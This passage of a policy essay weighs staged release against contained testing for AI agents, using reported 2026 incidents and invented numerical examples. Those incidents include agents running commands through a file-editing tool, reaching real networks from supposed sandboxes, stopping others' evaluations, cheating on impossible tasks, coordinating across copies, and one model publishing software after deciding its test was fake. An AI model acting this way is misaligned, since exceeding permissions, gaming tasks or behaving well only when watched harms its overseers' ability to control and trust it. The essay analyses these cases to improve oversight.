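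The agents' attacks are just as much of a problem for people who favor staged access. No outsider had asked for any of the attacks, so a shorter or better list of approved users would not have prevented them. The agents' targets weren't on any list either.

Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but went ahead because it had concluded that the internet was fake. Evaluation awareness, which usually makes people doubt a model's good behavior, led to bad behavior here. Training a model to recognize tests less often might therefore make it behave better in a badly isolated test. It would also make it harder to get the model to act accordingly when it is truthfully told that it is in a simulation.

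The damage was small this time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has good data for such a forecast, and Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and was arguing for a slowdown. But he counted Anthropic's own incidents as part of the same problem, and wanted every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it improved its safeguards.

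### When a small stage does all the damage

In the earlier invented example, staging alone was worth 5.7 and testing alone 4.1, because under staging a harmful model did only 5 percent of its full damage before the developer stopped it. An autonomous model might do all of its damage before it is stopped, in which case the value of staging would be 8.1 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.9.

| Policy | Harmful model does 5% of its damage during the stage | Harmful model does all of its damage during the stage |
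|---|---|---|
| Release with no check | −1 | −1 |
| Stage only | 5.7 | −1.9 |
| Contained test only | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Contained test, then stage | 6.3 | 3.3 |

With full damage, staging alone is worse than releasing the model with no check, because it delays the release without providing any protection. Adding staging to a contained test also lowers the value, from 4.1 to 3.3.

Most real cases will fall in between. If a harmful model does *d* percent of its full damage before the developer catches it, the stage alone is worth 6.1 − 0.08*d*, which is more than the test is worth if *d* is below 25. A developer that can switch off a misbehaving agent within minutes may learn more from a stage than from a test, while keeping the damage to a level it can accept.

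The test keeps its value of 4.1 only if it is fully contained. If a harmful model can do its full damage during the test, testing alone is worth −1.9, the same as staged access.

Containment also makes a test less realistic, so a model may recognize the test more easily and behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access gives a test against the danger. Suppose containment lowers the share of harmful models that the test catches from 60 percent to 40 percent. The test is then worth 2.1, about half as much as before but still far more than a test that lets damage spread beyond the network.

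Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to be enough. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger isolation and stricter controls on training among Anthropic's changes. Monitoring matters most in the example, because it lowers *d* when isolation fails.

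### Widening what a model may do

A developer can still release a model in stages, with each stage expanding what the model may do rather than who may use it. Recent incidents suggest which limits matter.

| Limit | Early stage | Later stage | Incident that shows why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read and edit test files | Run programs and send messages | An early Mythos Preview used a file-editing tool to run commands |
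| Network access | None | Approved sites, then the open internet | Claude models reached real organizations from a supposedly closed network |
| Permissions | One project | Shared systems | An early Mythos Preview stopped other people's evaluations |
| Length of task | An hour | Several days | Anthropic's 24-hour review did too little testing of long sessions |
| Number of copies | One | Thousands | About 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another |

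The number of copies matters even though each one has the same abilities. Suppose one run in 10,000 would try to contact other agents. With 100 independent copies, the chance that at least one tries is about 1 percent, but with 10,000 copies it is 63 percent. One attempt can also draw in agents that would never have started anything themselves. A single agent set up the message board that OpenAI's agents used, and more than 50 others found it within hours. Together they did things that none could have done alone, so a test of one agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

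These limits also interact, so an agent that is safe online for an hour and safe offline for a week may not be safe online for a week. Five limits with two settings each give 32 combinations, but a developer that widens one limit at a time tries only six of them, including the narrowest and the widest. A sensible rollout would leave the most dangerous combinations until last and never allow some of them.

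Tight limits can provoke the behavior they are meant to prevent. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access its task required, or when a fault stopped it from working. OpenAI's agents started to cheat when their tasks were impossible. Staff who see such attempts in an early stage should first check whether the agent could have done the job within its limits. The attempts still count against the agent, because agents will also encounter faulty tools and impossible requests in ordinary work, and a safe agent would report the problem and stop.

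The developer also has to enforce each limit with something other than an instruction. Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access, but the computers allowed it. Before each stage, staff could try to connect to outside systems from the agent's machine. They should also check the monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security workers on the company's report of that name, mentions a gap in a classifier that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months.

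To decide whether to move to the next stage, the developer needs to compare different kinds of incidents. METR (2026) rated known incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. A developer could allow a few cases of mild overreach at an early stage but stop at the first clear attempt to hide one, because an agent that conceals its actions makes the evidence for every later decision less reliable.

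Anthropic's new waiting period is a stage of this kind. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Staff can presumably use the model for other work in the meantime. The wait applies only to improving future models because a flawed model could affect its successor's training, and because models that speed up research leave people less time to find the flaws.

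In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Nolan points out that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. The TGN1412 drug trial showed that a wait has to be longer than the time it takes to notice harm. The Hugging Face attack took less than a week from the first message, so a company that was watching could have caught something like it within 14 days. Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for much longer. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and the company didn't find them until it looked in late July.

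This delay happened because nobody checked the transcripts, so a longer wait would not have helped unless Anthropic had also read them sooner. With good monitoring, two weeks is enough to reveal frequent problems, but it is probably too short to reveal behavior that appears once in a million sessions, unless the model does a lot of other work during the wait.

### Does good behavior carry over?

Giving a model more permissions in stages assumes that good conduct with a few permissions predicts good conduct with more. This is reasonable for people, up to a point. A bank lets a new employee approve small payments before large ones, but occasionally an embezzler behaves well until they are trusted with the large ones.

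This problem is worse with models, because all copies of a model share its faults and some models can recognize a trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being harmful and that each stage misses a harmful model half the time. If the stages are independent and a safe model always passes, a model that passes five stages has about a 0.3 percent chance of being harmful.

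If one in five harmful models recognizes every stage as a trial and behaves well throughout, the chance that a model is harmful after five clean stages is 2.4 percent, about seven times as high as if none did. More stages hardly help, because the chance cannot fall below 2.2 percent. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as signs of concealment inside the model.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after the British incident, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic could justify giving the newer models more freedom if training is the reason, but the improvement may disappear outside the test if it depends on that awareness.

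In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees the same problem with companies' alignment scores, because training may have taught the models to do well on those particular tests. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An outside auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests, but this doesn't make the results stronger evidence that the model is aligned.

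A stage gives more useful evidence when the agent does real work for an employee, because it then has less reason to treat the situation as artificial than an agent breaking into a fictional company. Random checks of ordinary sessions would show whether the agent behaves differently when nothing suggests a test. A developer can also change one limit for some agents without telling the model, then compare them with agents under the old limit. These methods can't show how an agent will use a permission that no earlier stage offered, such as access to payments.

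METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report gives another reason for caution. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

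Evaluators with employee-like access may reach a different view. But if the reviewers were right about the reason, a clean record mostly shows that the model couldn't do much harm. That record wouldn't apply to a more capable successor, which should start again with the narrowest permissions.
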